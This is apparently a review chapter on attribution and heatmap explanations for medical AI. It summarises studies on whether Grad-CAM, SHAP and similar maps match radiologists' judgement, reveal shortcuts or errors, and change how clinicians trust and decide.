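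Grouping similar attribution maps works best for finding shortcuts that appear in the same place in each image. If a chest tube lies in a different position in every radiograph, the maps that highlight it may not be similar enough to form a group. A rare shortcut can also go unnoticed in a larger group. Two maps that highlight the same part of the lung can be grouped together even if the network responded to an infection in one patient and a nodule in the other.

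Grouping cannot correct unfaithful maps. Maps that highlight an uninformative logo, like those in the study by Clark and colleagues, could form a clear group around an irrelevant object. But a developer with a few groups to examine instead of 100,000 maps has time to cover the object in those images and check whether the class score changes. The doctor with one patient's map benefits only indirectly, if the developer has used the grouping to fix the network before it reaches the clinic.

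## Do the highlighted regions match what radiologists mark, and do they reveal errors?

Researchers measure plausibility in radiology by comparing attribution maps with the regions radiologists mark for the same finding. For the maps to help with an individual patient, they would also have to match those regions more closely when the model's prediction is correct than when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this far less often.

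### Two ways to score a match

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the radiologist's outline and the highlighted region, divided by the total area they cover together. An attribution map has a value at every pixel, so the software first sets a cut-off and counts every pixel above it as highlighted. If the outline and the highlighted region each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. The other measure, the hit rate, is the fraction of maps whose highest-valued pixel falls inside the outline.

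IoU and hit rate can give very different scores for the same map. One cell of a Grad-CAM map can span 4 cm of the film. If that cell is centred on a nodule 1 cm across, the IoU is about 0.05, but the peak counts as a hit. Hits are easier to score on large findings in predictable places. An enlarged heart lies near the middle of almost every chest radiograph, so a fixed blob there would have a high hit rate whatever the network computed.

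We cannot tell from a low score on either measure whether the network or the map is at fault. The score is low when the network relies on a metal token and the map shows this faithfully, but also when the network uses the lungs and the map wrongly highlights other regions. The outline may also leave out legitimate evidence, such as a heart pushed to one side by a large pneumothorax.

### Seven methods compared with radiologists

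In October 2022, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta published the first benchmark to score attribution maps and radiologists on the same chest radiographs across many findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding in a test set of 668 radiographs. Three others provided the human scores by outlining the same findings and marking the most representative point of each. Harvard Medical School, where Rajpurkar was an investigator, said the result suggested that heatmaps may not be ready for clinical use.

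The seven methods were Grad-CAM, the related Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. All did worse than the radiologists. The best combination was Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, the architecture CheXNet uses. Its IoU was on average 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. These figures come from maps averaged over ten saved versions of the network. Maps from a single version, which a hospital might well use, had a lower IoU for every finding.

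The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the maps' IoU was 76% below the radiologists' and their hit rate was 66% below. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well (AUC 0.969), but the map's peak fell on the device only 36% of the time. Overlap was generally better for large findings and worse for long or irregular ones, as expected from a coarse grid.

For two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists, though not a significantly higher hit rate. Radiologists often disagree about where such findings end. Even for enlarged hearts, where they agreed most, the two groups' outlines had an average IoU of only 0.72.

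Grad-CAM generally did better than occlusion, the only perturbation-based method of the seven, so the use of backpropagation alone does not explain the gap between the methods and the radiologists.

### Brain scans with four images per patient

An MRI examination for a brain tumour usually produces several images of the same tissue. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested 16 attribution methods on a network that sorts gliomas, a type of brain tumour, into lower and higher grades. The network takes four types of image: T1, T1C (T1 after an injection of contrast agent), T2 and FLAIR. It classified about 88% of patients correctly.

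Six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, rated how closely the maps matched their clinical judgement. One said that T1C took up 90% of the time spent reading a scan. A surgeon also praised a map for marking the tumour well on FLAIR but gave it only 75 out of 100, commenting that it should have prioritised T1C.

The researchers turned these preferences into a score, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI):

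MSFI = Σₘ φₘ · pₘ / Σₘ φₘ

Here pₘ is the share of the map's positive attribution on image type m that falls inside the tumour outline. The weight φₘ is a Shapley value that measures how much the tumour on that image type contributes to the network's accuracy. The researchers computed it by blanking out the tumour on different combinations of the four images. Suppose T1C has a weight of 0.8, FLAIR 0.2 and the others 0. A map with 50% of its T1C attribution and 90% of its FLAIR attribution inside the tumour scores 0.58. A map with those percentages swapped scores 0.82.

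The formula does not capture part of the surgeon's complaint, because pₘ is a share within each image, so making the colours on T1C ten times fainter would not change the score. A separate test compared the total attribution on each image type with the network's reliance on it, and most methods did reasonably well. The surgeons' average ratings correlated equally (0.43) with MSFI and with the plain share of attribution inside the tumour, so the weighting brought the score no closer to their judgement. Their judgement was also an unreliable standard, since they rated maps for only two patients and their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

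To test faithfulness, Jin and colleagues made synthetic scans in which the tumour's shape on T1C always indicated the grade. They confirmed that the trained network relied on T1C and not on FLAIR, so a faithful map should mark the tumour on T1C. They also ran a deletion test on the real scans, measuring how much more accuracy suffered than with random deletion. Higher is better in all columns except the last:

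| Method | MSFI, real scans | MSFI, synthetic scans | Deletion test | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 62 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 2,018 |
| Gradient | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 989 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 341 |
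| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.6 |

The slow methods did not produce more plausible maps. Occlusion took about 260 times as long as DeepLIFT and put less of its attribution inside the tumour. LIME and Shapley value sampling did best in the deletion test, though, so the extra computation may have made their maps somewhat more faithful. Guided backpropagation had the highest synthetic score, but a method that tends to redraw the image could score well just because the tumour is conspicuous. Grad-CAM, the best method on chest radiographs, came last on both kinds of scan, so a ranking from one type of image may not hold for another.

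The researchers also checked whether the maps revealed wrong predictions. For 12 of the 16 methods, MSFI differed significantly between correct and wrong predictions. But the two sets of scores overlapped so much that a doctor could not have told from one patient's map whether the prediction was correct.

### Can a map warn of an error at a new hospital?

Networks often make more mistakes, or different ones, at a new hospital, so a warning sign for individual predictions would be most valuable there. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether attribution maps provide one. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on radiographs from the NIH, then tested both on new patients from the NIH, Stanford Hospital (the CheXpert collection) and two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions, each about one finding on one radiograph.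 Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false positives, depending on the network and the source of the radiographs.

The researchers first measured localisation on 520 findings from the 2022 benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Results varied greatly by finding. The convolutional network's Grad-CAM peak was inside the reference box for 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi. The transformer's peak was never on a pneumothorax at the NIH.

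The transformer classified almost as well as the convolutional network, with an average AUC of 0.837 against 0.847 at the NIH. Its weaker localisation is therefore probably due largely to Grad-CAM, which is poorly suited to transformers. The study did not include methods designed for transformers, such as AttnLRP.

Calculating a hit rate requires a radiologist's outline, which a hospital does not have for new patients. For error detection, the researchers used anatomical enrichment, which software can compute for any radiograph. It is the share of the attribution that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A uniform map scores 1. If the chest fills half the image and gets 80% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.6.

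The table shows how well enrichment and confidence each separate correct flags from false positives, measured by AUC. Confidence is the distance between the network's output and the threshold for raising a flag.

| Source | Enrichment, transformer | Enrichment, convolutional network | Confidence, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.524 | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.536 | 0.487 | 0.607 |
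| Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.618 | 0.685 |

To test whether enrichment could still catch errors that confidence missed, the researchers fitted error detectors with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients. Both versions used confidence and the agreement between the network's outputs for a radiograph and its mirror image. Adding enrichment changed the AUC by between −0.023 and +0.005 across the two networks and three sources, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011.

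The worst result, −0.023, was for the convolutional network in Hanoi, the only place where enrichment alone had been clearly informative. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong than others with similar confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the relation was reversed. LIME and SHAP maps showed the same reversal, so Grad-CAM was not the cause. When the researchers refitted the detector with labels from Hanoi, enrichment got a positive weight but still did not reliably improve the detector.

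Most of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings at each hospital. Suppose maps for enlarged hearts are always more concentrated on the chest than maps for pleural thickening. If most of the heart flags are wrong at one hospital and right at another, concentrated maps will go with errors at the first and correct flags at the second, even if the map is uninformative within each finding. Within individual findings, enrichment was close to chance at telling errors from correct flags at both the NIH and Hanoi. Label quality may also have contributed, because software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels.

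### Why a confident mistake can have a plausible map

A false positive for a nodule might come from a blood vessel seen end-on. The vessel produces strong activations in its part of the grid, which raise the class score. The convolutional network's map shows how the evidence in that score is distributed across the image, so it highlights the vessel but cannot show that the network misidentified it. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1, so errors with most of the evidence outside the chest were rare.

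Some of the NIH "errors" may also have been real findings that were missing from the reports. In those cases, the maps would look plausible because the network was right.

Confidence was a better guide than enrichment for reducing false alarms. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

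Maps did somewhat better at revealing missed findings. When the researchers refitted the detector with local labels, enrichment improved its AUC by 0.03 to 0.05 at Stanford. But software that shows maps only for flagged findings would give the radiologist no map in these cases, and the detection thresholds were a simpler problem to fix. With thresholds set at the NIH, the convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to under 1% at Stanford, although the network still ranked patients well. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using local labels to reset the thresholds.

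Enrichment is a coarse measure of plausibility. A map that highlights the right lung when the abnormality is in the left can score as high as a correct one, though a radiologist would notice the difference. The study rules out one automatic check across three sources, but it had no human readers, so it doesn't show what radiologists could detect by eye.

### Finding shortcuts during development

In a well-documented case, attribution maps helped to find shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built detectors the way several other teams had. The positive radiographs came mostly from figures in scientific publications and the negative ones from the NIH, so the networks could use any visual difference between the two collections to predict the diagnosis. They did very well on new images from these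 collections but lost half of their performance on radiographs from Spain.

The researchers found a possible reason in attribution maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often also highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows that authors had drawn on the images, and the image edges. They then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative radiograph, which changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image, a position more typical of the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

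The choice of map can affect what such a search finds. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, while finer gradient maps also marked tubes, monitor wires and annotations. The noisier gradient maps gave the developer more possible problems to investigate, though each would still need a test like the marker swap.

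*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the developer does not know what to look for. The researchers planted shortcuts in hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. In one version, every hand radiograph of a child before puberty had a hospital tag. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

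They used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag. A perfect match scores 1. These are the results for tagged hand radiographs:

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it to a considerable extent when the network did not, much like the maps of logos in Clark and colleagues' study.

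The maps could not highlight the tag on radiographs that lacked it, because a map can colour only what is in the image. If few training images contain the shortcut, a developer may never look at one that does. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, all four methods performed poorly even on images with the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the typical participant who saw the maps was more hesitant but still did not reject the classifier. Warning participants about possible shortcuts left the SmoothGrad median at 3. The median fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that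 measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, such as the tag.

The paper advises developers to compute maps on images that contain the suspected shortcut, for the class associated with it. This method works for objects with a definite position. *Mask of Truth* reports that SHAP maps revealed that a model used pacemakers to detect enlarged hearts, but warns that such maps may miss a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as a particular scanner's noise pattern.

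Testing at another hospital reveals some shortcuts that maps miss, but only those that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front or back, in both their datasets. A detector that relies on either could keep its accuracy at the new hospital without learning to recognise the disease.

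## Can clinicians understand attributions, and do they trust them?

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto to imagine that software had flagged a patient they had considered stable. The six in intensive care imagined an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the four in the emergency department imagined a program that ranked a patient as urgent although the patient looked well.

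The doctors wanted to know which variables had led to the prediction, so that they could compare them with their own judgement, especially if they disagreed with the model. Attribution methods are designed to show this. But the doctors also wanted to know how certain the model was, how the patient's condition had changed over time and what information the model lacked, and a list of scores doesn't include any of this. They wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next. A patient's age may raise the risk considerably, for example, but pointing this out doesn't help if doctors would do the same at any age.

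These doctors were describing what they wanted from hypothetical software, and they already knew something about machine learning. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* reports later interviews in which a clinician wanted to know why a diagnostic cut-off was 15 and not 20. Attributions can't explain that either, because they divide the model's output among its inputs and don't justify the threshold that someone applies to it.

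### Reading a SHAP chart

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed real explanations to 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Their prototype uses seven blood values to predict decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Each participant saw one patient's prediction explained in three ways. A bar chart gave the SHAP value of each blood test. A table of counterfactuals listed changes in the blood values that would lower the predicted risk. A rule from a method called Anchors listed two blood values that were enough for a high-risk prediction.

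Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked SHAP first. They liked the bars and colours, which let them see the most influential values quickly, and ten said the explanation agreed with their clinical judgement. NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain, had the largest influence, as a cardiologist would expect.

Several participants did not at first understand the axis labels and units, and one said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. A SHAP value is in the units of the model's output, so the bar for potassium shows a change in predicted risk, not an amount of potassium. A brief explanation cleared up the confusion, but doctors who use the software on their own may not get one.

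Participants also wanted to see the normal ranges of the blood tests. These ranges matter because SHAP usually compares a patient with the average of some dataset, not with a healthy person. In the data behind this prototype, 95 of 173 observations came from decompensated patients. If the software used that dataset for comparison, an abnormal blood value could lower the predicted risk because it was less abnormal than the average. Without the normal range, a doctor might conclude from the bar that the value was fine.

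Others wanted to see trends. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

More seriously, six participants misread the counterfactual table's three alternative scenarios as measurements of the same patient at successive times. They noticed or corrected the mistake because an interviewer was present.

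The interviews don't show how much of the preference for SHAP was due to the attribution method and how much to the format or the amount of information. The SHAP explanation was a chart covering all seven blood values, while the rule was a short text covering two, and many participants found the rule too simple. Two physicians had also checked beforehand that the example was clinically plausible, so participants never saw a SHAP chart that made no sense.

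### Felt and measured understanding

To test whether clinicians understand an explanation, researchers have to ask a question with a right answer, such as what the model would predict if one symptom were absent. Asking clinicians whether the explanation is clear only measures whether they feel they understand it.

Clinicians' understanding of attributions and their trust in them can differ considerably. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six types of AI output. How well they understood the output varied by type, and they often overestimated their understanding. This appears to be the study that Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) reported in *Translating the machine*, although its 27 participants were ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners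 and seven oncologists. The software analysed retinal scans for damage from cancer drugs, so the oncologists had a reason to use it but were reading images from outside their specialty. All three groups said they lacked knowledge about working with AI and wanted more training.

Clinicians can misread a heatmap while believing they understand it, because its colours already have other meanings in medicine. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* reports this problem in the grading of prostate cancer from tissue slides. One overlay showed the AI's classification on a scale from blue to red, where red usually meant malignant tissue. The explanation also used red, for the areas that had most influenced the classification. Participants found it hard to tell the two apart. A pathologist could therefore take red in the explanation to mean that the software had found cancer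 there, when the area had influenced the classification for some other reason.

Doctors may also expect a map to locate the lesion, when its purpose is to explain the model's prediction. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, some doctors preferred one type of explanation because it marked the lesion more accurately. A map that is faithful to the model may therefore look wrong to a doctor who expects an outline.

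### Why radiologists rated prostate maps poorly

In a 2024 study by Gulum and colleagues, which Ud Din and colleagues summarise, ten radiologists assessed explanations of a network that detects lesions on prostate MRI. They rated all the methods poorly, found the maps hard to interpret, had little trust in them and saw no clinical use for them. Their main complaint was that the maps marked the wrong places.

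The methods included Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT, which use backpropagation, as well as SHAP and a variant of LIME, which are perturbation-based and slower. Neither group satisfied the radiologists, so the poor ratings can't be due to backpropagation alone.

The radiologists could not tell whether the maps or the network were at fault, but they had good reason to be wary either way. Low trust may be the right response for the patient's sake when a map points away from the disease, even though it is a bad result for a developer who wants people to use the software.

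### Adding a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether clinicians respond better to SHAP values when someone has interpreted them. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They read patient vignettes, made a decision, saw the software's advice and then decided again.

All 63 clinicians rated three versions of the advice. The first gave only the result, the second added SHAP values, and the third also included a clinical explanation. The order varied between clinicians so that practice or tiredness would not favour one version.

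The experimenters measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is the change in a clinician's decision divided by the difference between the first decision and the advice. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the software recommends four, and the surgeon settles on three. The weight of advice is then 0.5. A surgeon who ignores the software scores 0, and one who follows it completely scores 1. Questionnaires covered trust, satisfaction with the explanation and usability. The averages were:

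| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (maximum 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (maximum 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (maximum 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every measure rose when SHAP was added and again when the clinical explanation was added. SHAP alone produced about half of the total gain in acceptance and two thirds of the gain in usability, so clinicians did not reject the bare SHAP values. They also didn't find that SHAP made the software more complicated. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the system was unnecessarily complex was 1.97 with or without SHAP, and 1.94 with both SHAP and the clinical explanation. The large rise in satisfaction is the least informative result because the first version had no explanation for clinicians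 to be satisfied with.

Staff could like the system more without clearly following it more. In surgical departments, usability scores rose from 57.9 to 69.1 and trust scores from 25.1 to 30.9, but acceptance rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In emergency departments, acceptance nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83.

The third version has more text than the second and includes medical reasoning that the SHAP values lack. Clinicians may have responded to the reasoning, to the ease of reading sentences instead of a chart, or just to the software offering more support for its advice. Telling these explanations apart would require testing more versions, such as one that puts the SHAP values into sentences without interpreting them and one that gives the clinical explanation without SHAP.

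### Format and content

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) separated format from content more carefully in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They explained the predictions of QCancer, a regression model that estimates cancer risk from a patient's characteristics and symptoms. In an earlier study, a chart of the model's weights had not increased British GPs' trust in its predictions, possibly because they found the chart hard to understand.

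The new study compared SHAP values in a chart, occlusion scores in a chart, and occlusion scores in sentences. Occlusion here replaces the patient's values, one at a time, with those of a healthy baseline patient. The participants were members of the public, standing in for patients, and medical students, standing in for doctors.

Rago and colleagues expected occlusion scores to be easier to understand than SHAP values because their calculation is simpler. Overall, participants did feel that they understood the occlusion scores better, and they trusted them more. But occlusion only did better than the SHAP chart when its scores were written as sentences, and had no advantage when they were also shown in a chart. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content.

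This makes it more likely that the clinical explanation in the transfusion experiment helped partly because it was text. The comparison is limited because medical students are not experienced surgeons, and Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP values in sentences. The cardiologists in Germany also leaned toward charts over text. One said that charts are much faster to grasp than text or numbers in everyday practice.

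The popular sentences are easy to read but harder to interpret correctly. One vignette describes a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, difficulty swallowing and loss of appetite, whose predicted risk of cancer of the oesophagus or stomach is 31.9%. According to the text, difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%. By the method's definition, this figure is in percentage points, so the prediction without the symptom would be 1.1%. A reader who took it as a relative increase would conclude that the risk without the symptom was about 24%.

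The text also lists other increases, including 28.743% for age and 22.111% for indigestion. The six figures add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times the risk they explain. This is possible because the factors reinforce one another, so removing any one of them removes a large part of the risk. SHAP values would add up to the difference between this patient's risk and the baseline patient's, but participants did not find the SHAP chart easier to understand or more trustworthy.

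### Clinicians who valued attributions

The most favourable evidence comes from *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. That sample is large for the field. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies and reports that studies typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians.

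The model was a deep network that uses 55 features, measured repeatedly during a hospital stay, to predict whether a patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants saw five patients, each with an attribution from integrated gradients, a counterfactual and a rule. After each explanation, they rated their agreement with statements about it, from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement:

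| Statement | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

All the averages are positive but below 1 ("I agree somewhat"), and attribution has the highest average in every row. The differences are statistically significant but small. When participants looked back on the three types at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

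Brown and colleagues also used a measure that did not depend on self-report. Clinicians ranked the five most important features for the patient's risk before and after seeing each explanation. On average, attributions changed the rank of 0.81 features, rules 0.68 and counterfactuals 0.54. Attributions had the most influence, but clinicians usually kept most of their original ranking.

More than three quarters of participants preferred to see only the few highest-scoring features, and nearly half wanted several types of explanation together. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to affect what they do.

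Participants rated these attributions as the easiest explanations to understand, but nobody tested whether they knew what the scores meant. The researchers had rescaled the scores, so a 4.5 for a patient's oxygen supply meant 4.5 standard deviations above the average score across all features and times. Rescaled scores no longer add up to the change in predicted risk, and a feature that raises the risk by less than the average gets a negative score.

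Other studies of trust also report mostly positive results, but they are less consistent. Of seven medical imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of the seven, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed.

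### When is trust warranted?

Trust is warranted to the extent that a doctor accepts correct predictions more readily than wrong ones, so more trust is an improvement only if it favours correct predictions. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 predictions are correct, and a doctor accepts half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. If an explanation leads the doctor to accept three quarters of each, trust has risen, but the doctor is no better at recognising errors and now accepts 15 wrong predictions instead of 10.

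Few of the studies above can measure this. In the transfusion experiment, any move towards the advice counted as acceptance. Brown and colleagues used five patients, all of whom the model rated as high-risk, and an experienced clinician had confirmed that they looked high-risk. More trust was probably appropriate for these patients, but the study could not show whether a wrong prediction would have made participants more cautious.

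Wysocki and colleagues found that explanations increased clinicians' trust when the AI agreed with expert opinion. When the AI was wrong about a complex case, experienced clinicians rightly trusted it less, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. This suggests that explanations can help readers who know enough to spot what is wrong, so less experienced clinicians may benefit least even though they need the most help.

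A smaller study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. It asked ten Italian doctors about predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. The doctors preferred SHAP to two other methods because it was simple. They accepted 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. The paper uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation creates unwarranted trust. Pairs of doctors also agreed poorly on how understandable and helpful the same explanations were, so an average rating may hide large differences between doctors.

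### The false reassurance argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argued that explanations of individual predictions are likely to reassure doctors without good reason. A heatmap marks a place but does not show what the network detected there, which could be a property of the image that no radiologist would consider. The doctor has to guess, and people tend to assume that the network used what they would have used themselves. A heatmap that highlights a sensible place then seems to confirm the prediction, regardless of what the network detected.

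The explanation can also fail independently of the model, so the doctor has two things to check. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommended that hospitals base their trust in a model on thorough testing in different populations, and saw explanations mainly as a tool for developers to find faults. Doctors already treat some drugs this way, prescribing them because trials have shown that they work, even though their mechanisms are poorly understood. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* similarly recommends that doctors treat heatmaps as information for a decision, not as proof that a model is safe.

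The best argument for explanations is that testing measures a model's accuracy across many patients, while a doctor has to decide about one. A model that is right for 95% of patients is still wrong for the other 5%, and its average accuracy doesn't show which patients those are. Haas and colleagues argue that explanations let clinicians compare a prediction with their own knowledge and decide when it needs more scrutiny.

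Suppose software warns that a patient is deteriorating, and the attribution shows that the main reason is a very high potassium level. The doctor knows that blood cells in this sample burst on the way to the laboratory, releasing potassium and making the result useless, so the doctor can discount the warning and order a new test. The attribution only has to identify correctly which input mattered for this to work, even though it does not explain how the model combines its inputs.

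The reply is therefore strongest for models with a modest number of meaningful inputs, because a bar labelled "potassium" needs much less interpretation than a red area on a radiograph. Even then, the reply still depends on the attribution being faithful and on the doctor knowing something that the model does not.

The reply has less support for images. A radiologist may notice that a map marks a metal token or an empty corner, and rightly distrust the prediction. But the studies by Chapagai and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues showed that the map of a wrong prediction is often as plausible as the map of a correct one, so a radiologist who takes a plausible map as confirmation can be falsely reassured.

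## Do clinicians decide better when shown attributions?

Doctors who see an attribution map normally see the model's prediction too. If their diagnoses improve, the prediction alone may be the reason, since an accurate classifier can help without explaining anything. To measure what the map adds, researchers must compare doctors who see both with doctors who see only the prediction. Comparing doctors who see both with unaided doctors measures the combined effect of the prediction and the map.

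Researchers must also analyse correct and wrong predictions separately, because when most predictions are correct, an attribution map that makes doctors follow the model more often can look like one that improves their judgement. Suppose a model that chooses between two diagnoses is right for 90 of 100 patients. Doctors follow its advice 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise choose the other diagnosis. They are then right for 74 patients. If seeing the map leads them to follow the advice 95% of the time, they are right for 86, although they are no better at spotting errors. At a hospital where the model is right for only 40 of 100 patients, the same change would reduce the number they diagnose correctly from 44 to 41.

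### A standard model and a biased one

A randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states made both comparisons. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

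The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with image-based explanations.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
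|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the standard model, the group that saw explanations gained 1.5 points more, but the two intervals overlap so much that this may be chance. With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but the difference is not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2).

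Given the interval, the explanations may have lowered accuracy slightly further, or they may have recovered well over half of the 11.3 points lost. Even at the favourable end, clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than with no AI, so a hospital could not rely on these explanations to protect patients from a biased model.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) tested a single attribution method with 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents. They read 25 brain MRI scans and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma.

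For each scan, the doctors first gave their own answer. They could change it after seeing the network's prediction, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did best in their tests of faithfulness to this network.

The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the network's prediction and 88.5% with the map as well. The prediction made a significant difference (p = 0.002), but the map did not (p = 0.35). The network was right on 88% of these scans, and the doctors did not do significantly better than that with either kind of help.

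The study's counts of individual decisions also show what happened when the network was right and when it was wrong:

| Help available | Doctors correct when the network was right (670 decisions) | Doctors correct when the network was wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 56% |
| Prediction | 91% | 47% |
| Prediction and map | 92% | 48% |

The prediction helped when it was right and misled some doctors when it was wrong. The map made little difference either way. After seeing it, doctors changed only 13 of 759 decisions, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse.

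The last column covers only the 3 scans, out of 25, that the network got wrong. The map may also have had less effect because the doctors saw it only after answering twice, and people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just confirmed. Assigning doctors to separate groups, as in the 457-clinician experiment, avoids this problem.

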